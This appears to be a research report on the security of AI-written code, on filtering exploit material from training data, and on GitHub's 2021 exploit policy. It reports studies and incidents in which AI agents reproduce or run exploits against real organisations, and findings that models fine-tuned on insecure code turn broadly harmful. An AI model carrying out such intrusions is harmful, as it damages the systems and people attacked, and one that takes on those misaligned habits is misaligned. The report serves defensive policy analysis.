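Pearce and colleagues counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the flaw, so their figure of 40 per cent is conservative. But because they chose situations where mistakes are likely, it is not the rate in everyday programming. They also did not check whether the programs worked.

Later, larger counts found more flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of some 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62 per cent were vulnerable. The models differed little and made broadly the same errors. This would be expected if the errors came from the public code that all the models learned from, but the models also received similar requests, which could explain the overlap.

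### Code that works and code that is secure

Newer benchmarks run each program against ordinary tests and then against real attacks. In BaxBench, models write the complete server side of a web application, in 392 combinations of task and programming framework. CWEval has 119 short tasks in five languages. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran several models on both benchmarks for *SoK*, a review of the field.

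Two other tests use large existing projects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected 186 open-source feature requests that human programmers had originally implemented with vulnerable code. The security company Endor Labs ranks coding agents, and Haynes (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records*, gives results for three models. The table shows percentages. The last column is calculated from the middle two, assuming for the last four rows that every secure solution also worked.

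| Test | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval, short tasks (Patir and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | 68.9 | 41.2 | 60 |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 84.9 | 60.5 | 71 |
| BaxBench, web applications (Patir and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B | 12.8 | 3.8 | 30 |
| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 52.6 | 34.2 | 65 |
| Feature requests (Zhao and colleagues) | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57 | 11.8 | 21 |
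| Endor Labs ranking (Haynes) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 9 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 62.6 | 17.3 | 28 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.1 | 22.9 | 25 |

All of these tests use tasks that are easy to get wrong, so everyday rates are probably lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 GitHub files that their developers had marked as AI-written. The scan found at least one flaw of a known type in 12.1 per cent of them. That figure may be too low, because scanners miss many flaws.

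### Whether better programmers write safer code

The same article cites a test in which 45 per cent of AI-written code samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. The best models now do better on short tasks. In *SPLASH*, Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on 899 short tasks with security tests. Depending on the model, between 24 and 60 per cent of the working programs were insecure. On 80 of the tasks, the figure was 6 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

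On work in large projects, models that solve more tasks do not always write more secure code. Opus 4.6 solved far more of Endor Labs' tasks than GPT-5.4 but wrote fewer secure solutions. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the share of working solutions rose by about 7 points, while the share of secure ones nearly tripled. Something other than general programming skill must have improved, and Haynes's figures do not show what. Anthropic had also tried to reduce Opus 4.7's hacking skills, yet the model set a record for secure code. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to weaken a model's attack skills without making its own code less safe.

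Much of the remaining problem seems to be that models don't apply what they know. Patir and colleagues wrote 6,382 questions on published rules for secure coding, such as checking any input that an attacker could control. The four models they tested averaged between 86 and 97 per cent. One of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote a secure application in only 3.8 per cent of its attempts at BaxBench. Rahman and colleagues found that a capable model may write code that stores a password in a weak form, then point out the weakness when asked to review that code.

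Prompting a model to consider security helps somewhat. A prompt that mentioned security raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's share of secure, working solutions on CWEval from 60.5 to 72.3 per cent. When the model had to criticise and rewrite its own code, nearly all of its working programs were secure, but the share that worked fell from 84.9 to 59.7 per cent. In one case the model switched to a stronger type of encryption that the rest of the program could not read. Older models responded less. In *Broken by Default* (2026), security instructions lowered the average rate of vulnerable code only from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, with almost no change for flaws in memory allocation. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that frontier models told to write secure code still had vulnerability rates above 13 per cent.

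### Copying the code next door

The clearest evidence that models imitate insecure code concerns code in the projects they work on, rather than code in their training data. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took 20 known memory flaws in real C and C++ projects, removed the code around each one and asked agents to write the missing code. Every task had two versions with the same request. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check, and in the other it did not.

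GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91 per cent of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42 per cent when it was not. Across five leading models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points. The effect was much smaller when the agents wrote a new web application beside existing ones that they didn't need to read. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

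Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, and the agents found the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, the agents pointed to another place in the project in 76.5 per cent of cases. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it, and telling them to follow the project's style widened it.

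A developer could not prevent this by cleaning the training data. An agent that had never seen a missing length check in training would still see one in Papercrane's code and might well copy the mistake. It might be more likely to do so if it had also never read why the check matters.

### Removing flawed code from the training data

To measure the influence of the training data itself, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. Improta and colleagues did this with a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, an open code model. They fine-tuned one copy on all 4.4 million functions and another on the 4.16 million that remained after they removed every function with a flagged problem or a syntax error. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 descriptions.

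Semgrep flagged 5.85 per cent of the functions the first copy wrote and 2.16 per cent of those the second wrote. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the first copy solved 51 per cent and the second 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing about 6 per cent of the training functions more than halved the share of functions flagged, with almost no loss of correctness.

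Security issues fell by 45 per cent, while issues of all kinds fell by 69 per cent. Security issues made up 6.87 per cent of the 73,251 issues in the first copy's output (about 5,030) and 12.29 per cent of the 22,466 in the second's (about 2,760). One reason for the smaller fall may be that the model had already learned from 2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which the experiment did not change.

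Improta and colleagues also used Semgrep both to choose what to remove and to grade the results, so the second copy may have learned only to avoid the patterns that Semgrep looks for. Many flaws have no such pattern because they come from a missing check. Rahman and colleagues confirmed flaws by running attacks, and found that four scanners together had reported a matching problem in only 15 per cent of the insecure programs and in 12 per cent of the secure ones.

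Xia and Alalfi's experiment was similar but much smaller. They fine-tuned the CodeT5 model on data with and without the functions that Bandit had flagged, then gave each version five requests. Most of the answers did not work. The one clear difference was in the database query, which the model trained on the flagged functions built by joining strings and the other wrote with placeholders. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak, and this difference rests on a single query.

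Experiments that add flawed code to training data support the same conclusion. Improta and colleagues cite earlier work by Cotroneo and colleagues, who found that models wrote more vulnerable code as the share of vulnerable examples in a small fine-tuning set grew. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a few crafted files in the training data can steer a code model towards insecure suggestions. Together these results make a strong case that training data influences the security of a model's code, but none of them shows how large the effect would be if a developer cleaned the whole pretraining corpus of a leading model.

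### Repairing and labelling

A developer could also keep the flawed code and show the model what is wrong with it. SVEN, a method introduced in *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), uses real code changes that fixed vulnerabilities. Its dataset has 803 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, covering nine types of weakness, according to *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026). SVEN does not change the model's parameters. It learns two prefixes, short sequences of numbers that go in front of the user's request, one to make secure code more likely and the other to make vulnerable code more likely. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that this approach raised the share of secure programs from the model CodeGen-2.7B from 59 to 92 per cent.

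These gains partly reflect how the researchers measured them. SVEN and several later projects tested security on one set of tasks and correctness on another, so a program could count as secure even if it didn't work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) tested both on the same programs and found that such methods often broke code that had worked, sometimes by deleting the vulnerable part.

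SafeCoder, from *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (2024), adds pairs of secure and insecure programs to ordinary fine-tuning, rewarding the model for the secure version and penalising it for the insecure one. When the researchers removed the penalty and trained only on the secure programs, security fell by 5.1 per cent in one small model and 10.6 per cent in another. This is the most direct evidence that a model learns something from insecure code marked as insecure that it does not learn from secure code alone.

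Patir and colleagues later tested SafeCoder on Qwen2.5-14B, running both attacks and ordinary tests on the same programs. On BaxBench, the share of secure, working applications rose from 3.8 to 8.4 per cent, or from about 15 to 33 of the 392 tasks. On CWEval, it fell from 41.2 to 40.3 per cent, a difference of one task. A model trained in secure coding through reinforcement learning did worse than the original on CWEval and slightly better on BaxBench.

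| Change to the training data | Model | Effect on security | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing flagged functions (Improta and colleagues) | DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | Security issues down 45% | 51% to 50% on HumanEval |
| Pairs with learned prefixes (SVEN) | CodeGen-2.7B | Secure programs up from 59% to 92% | Possibly worse |
| Pairs with a penalty (SafeCoder), on BaxBench | Qwen2.5-14B | Secure and working up from 3.8% to 8.4% | Working up from 12.8% to 17.1% |
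| The same, on CWEval | Qwen2.5-14B | Secure and working 41.2% to 40.3% | Working down from 68.9% to 65.5% |

Other results are modest too. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) found fine-tuning more reliable than prompting, and cites gains of about 6.4 per cent in C and 5.4 per cent in C++ from training on fixes. In *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards*, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write fixes for real vulnerabilities, then rewarded the model they were training for the tokens that make code safe. They report fewer vulnerabilities and better code overall. Developers could also repair the training data. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) tests a way to fix files in The Stack v2, whose full version has more than 3 billion files.

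### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 on conversations in which the assistant answered with code containing security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, and they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This broader effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the code was secure, or when the conversations presented the same kind of insecure code as educational.

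That last control suggests that the flaws themselves did not cause the change. An assistant that gives a user dangerous code without a warning is behaving badly, and the fine-tuning plausibly taught the model to behave like such an assistant in general.

Ordinary pretraining data differs from the data Betley and colleagues used for fine-tuning. A vulnerable login page on GitHub is usually an honest mistake, with no assistant and no deceived user, and it sits among a great deal of sound code. Their result therefore gives little reason to expect that such files make a model malicious, though their experiment did not test pretraining. It matters more for post-training, where the examples are often answers from an assistant. If a developer collects those answers from a model that writes insecure code, some will closely resemble the harmful fine-tuning data. The educational control also supports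 labelling, since a flawed example with an explanation is much closer to the harmless version of the experiment.

### Bad habits and useful examples

A model could recognise the unsafe database query from general knowledge of how databases read commands, as leading models do with flaws that nobody has described. But weaker models seem to need examples of unsafe code, since the small model MiST became better at telling vulnerable functions from repaired ones after training on extra security text.

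Models learn more from flawed code than the habit of writing it, so removing the code would also remove useful training material. Labelling the code keeps that material, but it requires finding the flaws and marking them correctly, and scanners are not accurate enough to do that across a whole corpus. Fixes from real projects are the most promising source of labels, because the programmers have already shown which version was wrong.

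An ordinary cybersecurity filter might make a model's code less secure. A classifier trained on vulnerability records and exploit write-ups would delete articles explaining why it is dangerous to build a database query by joining user input into a string. It would keep login pages that do this, because they don't mention security. The model would still learn the insecure pattern, but without the explanations of why to avoid it. A filter that kept security advice and code fixes would avoid most of this problem.

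No study appears to have removed vulnerable code from a model's training data and then measured both how securely the model writes code and how well it detects flaws. Improta and colleagues, like Xia and Alalfi, tested only code writing. Patir and colleagues came closest, because they also tested knowledge of secure-coding rules. SafeCoder's knowledge score stayed within one point of the original model's, but SafeCoder adds marked examples instead of removing any. Answering questions about rules is also easier than finding a flaw in a program.

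The missing experiment would take little computing power on a small scale. Improta and colleagues have published their data and scripts, and each of their two models took about 48 hours to train on three ordinary graphics cards. Researchers could retrain both models, show each one pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, and ask which is which. A model with 1.3 billion parameters may be too weak to do better than guessing, in which case they would have to repeat the comparison with a larger model.

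## What does filtering add when the exploits are already public?

Almost everything a cyber filter removes from pretraining data is still on the web, where attackers can read it. A filter therefore prevents harm only if a model trained on the material helps attackers more than a model that has to look it up. For a published exploit against a particular flaw, the difference is close to zero, because an agent with web access can fetch the exploit. Filtering probably matters more for general exploitation techniques, since an agent that was not trained on text about a technique may not search for it.

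### The argument from public availability

A filter's counterfactual value is the harm it prevents when attackers can look up whatever it removed. Suppose 100 people try to break into unpatched Papercrane servers with a model's help, and 40 succeed with an unfiltered model. With a filtered model and no other source, 5 succeed, so the filter appears to prevent 35 break-ins. But if 37 succeed after downloading the published exploit and giving it to the filtered model, the filter's counterfactual value is only 3 prevented break-ins.

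The argument that this value is close to zero has three premises:

1. A model learns about attacks from material that someone has published.
2. Anyone who can run a model can also find that material, quickly and at almost no cost.
3. A filtered model that is given the material can use it about as well as a model trained on it.

If all three are true, removing published exploits from training data prevents almost no harm, while defenders still bear the cost.

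The first premise describes pretraining well, but it leaves out what a model learns from practice, which an attacker cannot download as a document. The argument therefore does not apply to removing security tasks from post-training.

### How many flaws attackers can look up, and how many they use

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020), in *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, studied 75,807 CVEs over six years and found exploits for 3,164 of them in two public collections. About 4.1 per cent had one within a year. When exploits did appear, the median delay was two days, but some took so long that the mean was 91 days.

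The share of CVEs with a public exploit is now higher. In *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*, Condon (2026) counts more than 14,000 exploits for more than 10,000 of the CVEs numbered for 2025. VulnCheck (2026) reports more than 48,000 new CVEs that year, so about a fifth had at least one exploit. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier one, because VulnCheck searches more than 500 sources. Condon also attributes part of the recent growth to AI-written code, much of which does not work or is fake.

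Attackers use only a small fraction of these exploits. Much of the research on this concerns the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), its inputs include the age of the flaw, online mentions and whether exploit code is public. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (2024), which builds on EPSS, quotes an estimate that attackers have been seen exploiting 2 per cent of published vulnerabilities. For CVEs from 2025, Condon gives 1 per cent by the end of that year, a share that will rise as attackers exploit more of them. Even if every one of those exploited flaws had a public exploit, attackers would have exploited only about one in 20 of the 10,000 flaws for which an exploit existed.

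Flaws that attract many attackers tend to be well documented, as React2Shell was. A website can make an exploit harder to find by taking it down, as GitHub did with one in 2021, but filtering training data doesn't change what people can find online.

### The time from disclosure to attack

Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that VulnCheck first saw evidence of attacks on 884 vulnerabilities in 2025. For 28.96 per cent of them, the attacks began on or before the day the CVE was published, up from 23.6 per cent in 2024. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (2026) reports a share of 23.43 per cent for the first half of 2026. The median time from CVE publication to evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

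The number of new flaws attacked within 31 days of publication stayed at roughly 200, although the number of new CVEs had grown by 45 per cent in six months. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation. Garrity calls AI's impact so far "real but modest".

A pretraining filter can do little about attacks on flaws newer than the model's training data, because even an unfiltered model has to look those up. It affects only the model's memory of older exploits. These still matter because many machines go unpatched for years, but they are also the exploits that people have had the most time to copy, explain and build into free tools.

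### Retrieval as a substitute for training

A model can use what it learned in training or what is in its prompt. An agent with web access can add information to its prompt whenever it needs to. It can search for a product's name and version, then read an advisory or write-up before choosing its next step.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a coding agent that was asked to repair a known flaw in a compression package. Its first four actions after reading the bug description were web requests, and the fourth fetched the published fix. Public bug reports and advisories appear in search engines within hours, so an attacker's agent could find the same pages. Turning off the search tool is not enough to prevent this, because an agent that can run commands can also download files.

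The best-known experiment on retrieval, now mainly of historical interest, is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024). It tested a simple agent with a web browser, a search engine and a command line on 15 published flaws. When given the CVE description, the agent running on GPT-4 exploited 13 of the flaws (87 per cent) in at least one of five attempts, compared with only one (7 per cent) without the description. Eleven of the flaws had been published after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them, so it could not have been relying on memory for those.

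Without the description, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those flaws. The agent had a search engine but lacked a clear idea of what to search for. Retrieval replaces training most easily when an attacker already knows which flaw to use. *CVE-Bench* (2025) found a smaller gap, with agents running on GPT-4o exploiting up to 25 per cent of a set of web vulnerabilities when told about the flaw and up to 13 per cent when not.

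*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) followed the GPT-4 experiment on a much larger scale. It describes CVE-GENIE, a system of cooperating agents that collects a CVE's description, advisory and patch, installs the vulnerable software version, writes an exploit and then writes a program to check that the exploit works. Other agents review each stage for mistakes and shortcuts. The system reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs at an average cost of $2.77 each. All of them were published after the underlying models' training data ended.

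Ullah and colleagues also tested the system with documents withheld, using 15 CVEs that it could reliably reproduce with full information. It reproduced 11 without the advisory or any proof of concept, 10 without the patch, and 9 with only the description. For one flaw, it compensated for the missing advisory by reading a test that the software's maintainers had added with their fix. The test document that Papercrane's maintainers added could help an attacker in the same way.

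These results overstate the threat in one respect. Reproducing a flaw can mean just crashing a program, and only about 3 per cent of the 841 CVEs were memory errors, which are among the hardest flaws to exploit to take control of a machine.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* had the same weakness: they could use hazardous biology information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text partly made up for this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the text in the prompt.

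### Having an exploit and being able to adapt it

In the biology tests, the passage in the prompt contained the answer to the question, but an exploit in the prompt often has to be adapted before it works on the target. Suppose the published Papercrane exploit was written for version 4.1 on one operating system, and the target runs version 4.0 on another. The program's memory is arranged differently, so the exploit only crashes the program. To adapt it, the attacker has to understand why the exploit's author chose each value and work out new ones.

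Several experiments have given different models the same information, and the results varied widely. Fang and colleagues gave the CVE descriptions to GPT-3.5 and eight open models, and none of them exploited any of the flaws. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among much stronger models. Its agents received a vulnerable program and its patched version in compiled form, but had no source code, description of the flaw, or web search. The table shows the percentage of 100 tasks that each agent completed.

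| Agent's model | Triggered the flaw | Built a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 | 0 |

On 20 of these tasks, having the patched program raised GPT-5.6's successes from two to five. Kimi K3 had the same pair of programs and triggered most of the flaws, but it never built an exploit.

Skill therefore matters a great deal, but this supports filtering only if the models that fail lack specialised techniques rather than general ability. *Aftershock* (2026) offers some evidence that not knowing a technique can limit agents. Its agents turned known Linux kernel flaws into 17 verified exploits for Android phones, with no guidance on exploitation. They ran out of budget on three flaws for which people had already published exploits. The researchers suspect that the agents did not know certain kernel techniques, but note that another run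 might have succeeded by chance.

Explanations of such techniques are public too, and a capable agent could search for them. But it would have to recognise that it needed a particular technique, then learn it from a few pages in the middle of the work. The main uncertainty in the argument is how much worse this is than having learned the technique in training. Researchers could measure the difference by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same exploit tasks, once with access to the explanations and once without.

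### Speed and scale

An attacker who could find and adapt an exploit by hand might still do far more damage with an agent. Ullah and colleagues cite an earlier project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or nearly ten hours per flaw. In their preliminary tests, CVE-GENIE took an average of about 18 minutes per successful reproduction. The two sets of flaws were of different kinds, but the time saved is large enough to change how many targets are worth attacking.

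For example, GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reports that in August 2026 a probably Russian-speaking attacker directed AI agents running on a DeepSeek model against PaperCut, a program for managing office printers. The maker had published an advisory four days earlier. The agents downloaded the advisory and the old and new versions of the software, searched for public exploits, and compared the versions to find the flaws. They broke into a first victim in just under four hours. Once the full campaign began, they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and eventually into 395.

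A pretraining filter could not have removed the crucial documents, because they were only days old. It might have made the agents less familiar with the next steps, such as collecting passwords and taking over the rest of a victim's network. But the attacker had already assembled about two dozen public tools for that work. They also used a pair of flaws from 2021 on networks whose owners had never fixed them, and instructions for exploiting such old flaws are easy to find. The agents gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations, so greater skill could still have helped the attacker.

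A filter might make each attack a little slower and more expensive. In the case where CVE-GENIE had only a short description, it needed two runs, 20 minutes and $4.50, compared with nine minutes and 67 cents when it had the description and the patch. A few extra dollars would not deter someone attacking one valuable company. They matter more to someone attacking thousands of small ones, but such an attacker can develop the exploit once and reuse it.

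### Models without internet access

A model cannot look up public exploits if it cannot reach the web. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) names the lack of web search as a main weakness of its agent, which sometimes overlooked known flaws in the machines it was testing. An attacker might still run an agent without web access to avoid leaving a trail of searches, or because the agent has to work inside a network cut off from the internet.

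An attacker can largely get around filtering by keeping a local library of public exploits. *Hackers or Hallucinators* (2026) compared several automated penetration testing systems on a known flaw in the Apache web server. Systems that relied on the DeepSeek model's own knowledge could not consistently connect the server to the published flaw or produce a working attack. Another system got the guidance it needed from a stored collection of proofs of concept. Such a collection takes up little space. The exploit archives Ampel and Samtani gathered contain about 11 million words, or less than 70 megabytes at six bytes a word.

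People who run open-weight models on their own computers usually still have internet access, so their agents can search the web. In most misuse of open models, an agent can therefore search for the information that filtering removed from the training data.

### Flaws with no public exploit

Attackers can look up an exploit only if someone has published one, and about four-fifths of the CVEs from 2025 had none. Condon reports that even among the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks, a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. More than half of the flaws in that group were discovered because attackers were already using them as zero-days.

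When a flaw has no public exploit, a filtered model has nothing ready-made to retrieve, so an attacker needs a model that can write the exploit. Filtering could make the most difference here. It would have to weaken the model's grasp of exploitation techniques, because general coding ability and the patch are often enough to locate the flaw. An attacker may need very little information to start. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes someone whose agents found an exploit before the patch was public, "just by knowing roughly what it was about".

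Even the best agents are still unreliable at this work. GPT-5.6 succeeded 20 times in *CyberBinGym* with several common defences switched off, but could repeat only two of those successes with the defences on. A filter that removed a modest amount of technique might therefore prevent a good share of such exploits today. That effect would shrink as models' general ability improves. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests that removing cyber data only from later training has little effect.

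### Which attackers a filter would hinder

The table assumes that a filter removes write-ups and exploit code from every stage of training but leaves general coding ability intact. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, since no experiment has compared these groups.

| Attacker | What they want from the model | Likely effect of a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner with a known exploit and unpatched targets | Help finding and running it | Almost none if the model can search the web |
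| Beginner whose exploit does not fit the target | Diagnosis and adaptation | Some, if the model has lost specialised techniques |
| Criminal group attacking many organisations | Speed and automation | Small, because it can prepare documents and tools once |
| Anyone running an agent without a connection | Knowledge stored in the model | Large at first, small once they add a library |
| Expert exploit developer or state-backed team | Time saved on difficult work | Very small |

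The case for filtering is strongest when the attacker is a beginner, but only if the published exploit fails. A skilled person can often see why it failed and supply the missing step, whereas a beginner depends on the model to do so. A beginner may also be unable to tell a working exploit from the many fake ones. An unfiltered model might recognise a fake at once, while a filtered one might have to test it first, which an agent can do given enough time.

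Filtering hinders experts little because they can fill the gaps themselves. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an example. A Chinese-speaking attacker, a self-described security researcher, let a DeepSeek agent choose its own targets. The agent downloaded public exploits for two products but compromised no systems, because every vulnerable target it found either lacked a setting that the exploit required or demanded a login. Working by hand with different exploits, the attacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. Filtering the agent's training data would have made little difference to this attacker.

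## What happened when GitHub removed a working exploit in 2021?

In March 2021 the code-sharing site GitHub, which Microsoft owns, took down an exploit for Microsoft's email software while attackers were using the same flaws against tens of thousands of servers. Copies remained on other sites, and security researchers objected. Three months later GitHub adopted a policy that explicitly allows exploit code, except in live attacks that use GitHub to deliver it. A developer filtering training data can't apply that exception, because the text of an exploit doesn't show who is using it or how many machines still have the flaw.

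### The flaws and the exploit

Exchange Server is email software that organisations run on their own machines. ProxyLogon is the name for four vulnerabilities in it, two of which together let an outsider get past the login and run commands on the server. According to The Record's *PoC released for Microsoft Exchange ProxyLogon vulnerabilities*, a Chinese state-sponsored group called Hafnium used them for almost two months before Microsoft announced the attacks and released patches in early March. Other groups then began using them too, and by 10 March the security company ESET had counted at least ten.

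Many owners had not yet installed the patches. A Dutch non-profit put the number of unpatched servers at 46,000, while Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) cites a Palo Alto Networks estimate of 125,000.

On 10 March the independent researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept on GitHub that combined the two flaws. Others had posted supposed ProxyLogon exploits there in the days before, but most were jokes or did not work. Jang's did not run as posted either, and Malwarebytes (2021) quotes Jang as saying it would crash with many errors. However, researchers who examined it told The Record it was easy to adjust. Jang said the aim was to warn server owners to patch while they still could.

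GitHub removed the code within hours. According to Vice, GitHub said it did so because the page held "proof of concept code for a recently disclosed vulnerability that is being actively exploited". Jang told Vice that the removal was acceptable, though the code would have helped people studying the flaw.

### The argument over the removal

Other researchers were much angrier than Jang. Dave Kennedy, the founder of TrustedSec, objected that Microsoft had removed a researcher's exploit for a Microsoft product it had already patched. Some critics suspected a double standard, since GitHub hosted exploits for other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins of the security company Kryptos Logic replied that he had seen GitHub remove exploits for other companies' software too, and doubted that Microsoft was involved.

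Tavis Ormandy, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, conceded that nobody can share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher’s Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security argued that a public exploit can push organisations to patch. Matt Graeber of Red Canary thought researchers should keep the exploit private and publish defensive advice based on it. Hutchins called releasing a complete exploit reckless, and thought the patch did not justify it when more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched.

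Much of this depends on who Jang's code would have helped. The ten groups already had their own exploits, so it could mainly have helped less capable criminals. Security Affairs reported that the DearCry ransomware was exploiting the flaws by the following week, but did not connect it with Jang's code.

The exploit remained available after GitHub removed it. Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021) notes that the code was still on GitLab, a competing site, and Packet Storm found it on archive sites. Malwarebytes described some people trying to publish ProxyLogon exploits while others tried to stop them.

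The security company Tenable argued in *GitHub’s Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that attackers kept the code while defenders lost the chance to analyse it. But defenders could open the GitLab copy as easily as attackers could. The removal probably hindered neither group much, since anyone able to repair Jang's code could also have found a copy.

### The draft and the consultation

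GitHub's rules at the time banned "any active malware or exploits". Read literally, the ban covered Metasploit, which GitHub hosted without complaint. On 29 April GitHub proposed new wording. Hanley (2021), GitHub's chief security officer, wrote in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* that the company wanted to separate actively harmful content from "at-rest" code that supports research.

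GitHub staff member vollmera (2021) opened a public thread for comments on the draft, and many of the replies were hostile. One researcher pointed out that attackers' software already downloaded the researcher's code automatically, which would technically break the proposed rule. Another raised mimikatz, a tool that helped expose weaknesses in how Windows handles passwords and that nearly every attacker also uses. A third asked whether viruses from the 1990s, which still infect old industrial machines, counted as active attacks. Another concern was that attackers might deliberately misuse a defensive tool to get GitHub to delete it.

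Some people proposed their own rules. One person suggested allowing only a basic proof of concept for the first 30 days after a patch, and ready-to-run versions and Metasploit modules after that. The same person had seen companies use the existence of a Metasploit module to decide which patches to install first, which supports Moussouris's point. Another person suggested slowing downloads of code that malware was fetching, or requiring a login for them.

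GitHub replied that it did not want to judge the intent behind dual-use projects and revised the text twice. It adopted the final version on 4 June.

| Version | What GitHub forbade |
|---|---|
| Before June 2021 | Content that contains or installs "any active malware or exploits" |
| Draft of 29 April | Malware or exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm" |
| Adopted 4 June | Using GitHub in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm |

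### What the policy permits and forbids

GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits dual-use security tools and research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. GitHub assumes that people who post them mean well. It forbids using the site to deliver malicious programs or to control hacked machines. It defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or loss of data.

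The intent that matters is mostly the purpose a project had before anyone abused it. If the researcher who found the Papercrane flaw posts the proof of concept to show people the problem, and criminals later copy it, the researcher has broken no rule. If a criminal sets up a GitHub page so that hacked servers can fetch the same file, the page breaks the rule, although the code is identical.

GitHub may make an exception for dual-use code and restrict a particular copy when abuse is very widespread and attackers are using GitHub to distribute the code. It normally does this by requiring a login, which stops malware from fetching the file automatically but lets researchers read it. GitHub removes code only as a last resort, keeps restrictions temporary where feasible, and does not try to purge other copies, and the owner can appeal.

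The reason GitHub gave in March 2021 would not meet this standard. GitHub pointed out that attackers were exploiting the flaw, but the new standard is whether they are using the copy on GitHub. If they had been, GitHub would still have had to disable Jang's page, because Jang had posted the code as a gist, a short standalone page that GitHub cannot put behind a login.

GitHub's current policy matches the 2021 announcement on all these points, and the company does not appear to have changed its substance since.

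### How GitHub has applied it since

GitHub's removal of plain malware is uncontroversial but incomplete. In July 2025 it removed three accounts that a criminal service was using to distribute malware (Goodin, 2025, *GitHub abused to distribute payloads on behalf of malware-as-a-service*). In June 2026 the security company Deep Specter counted 151 GitHub repositories still serving malicious files after an outbreak of self-spreading malware, according to The Record.

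GitHub faced a harder case in May 2026. A researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, angry at how Microsoft had handled their reports, had published exploits for six Windows flaws without warning the company. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers then used three of them. GitHub closed the researcher's account around 23 May. The researcher moved the code to GitLab, which suspended the new account on 26 May, according to Cybersecurity News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026).

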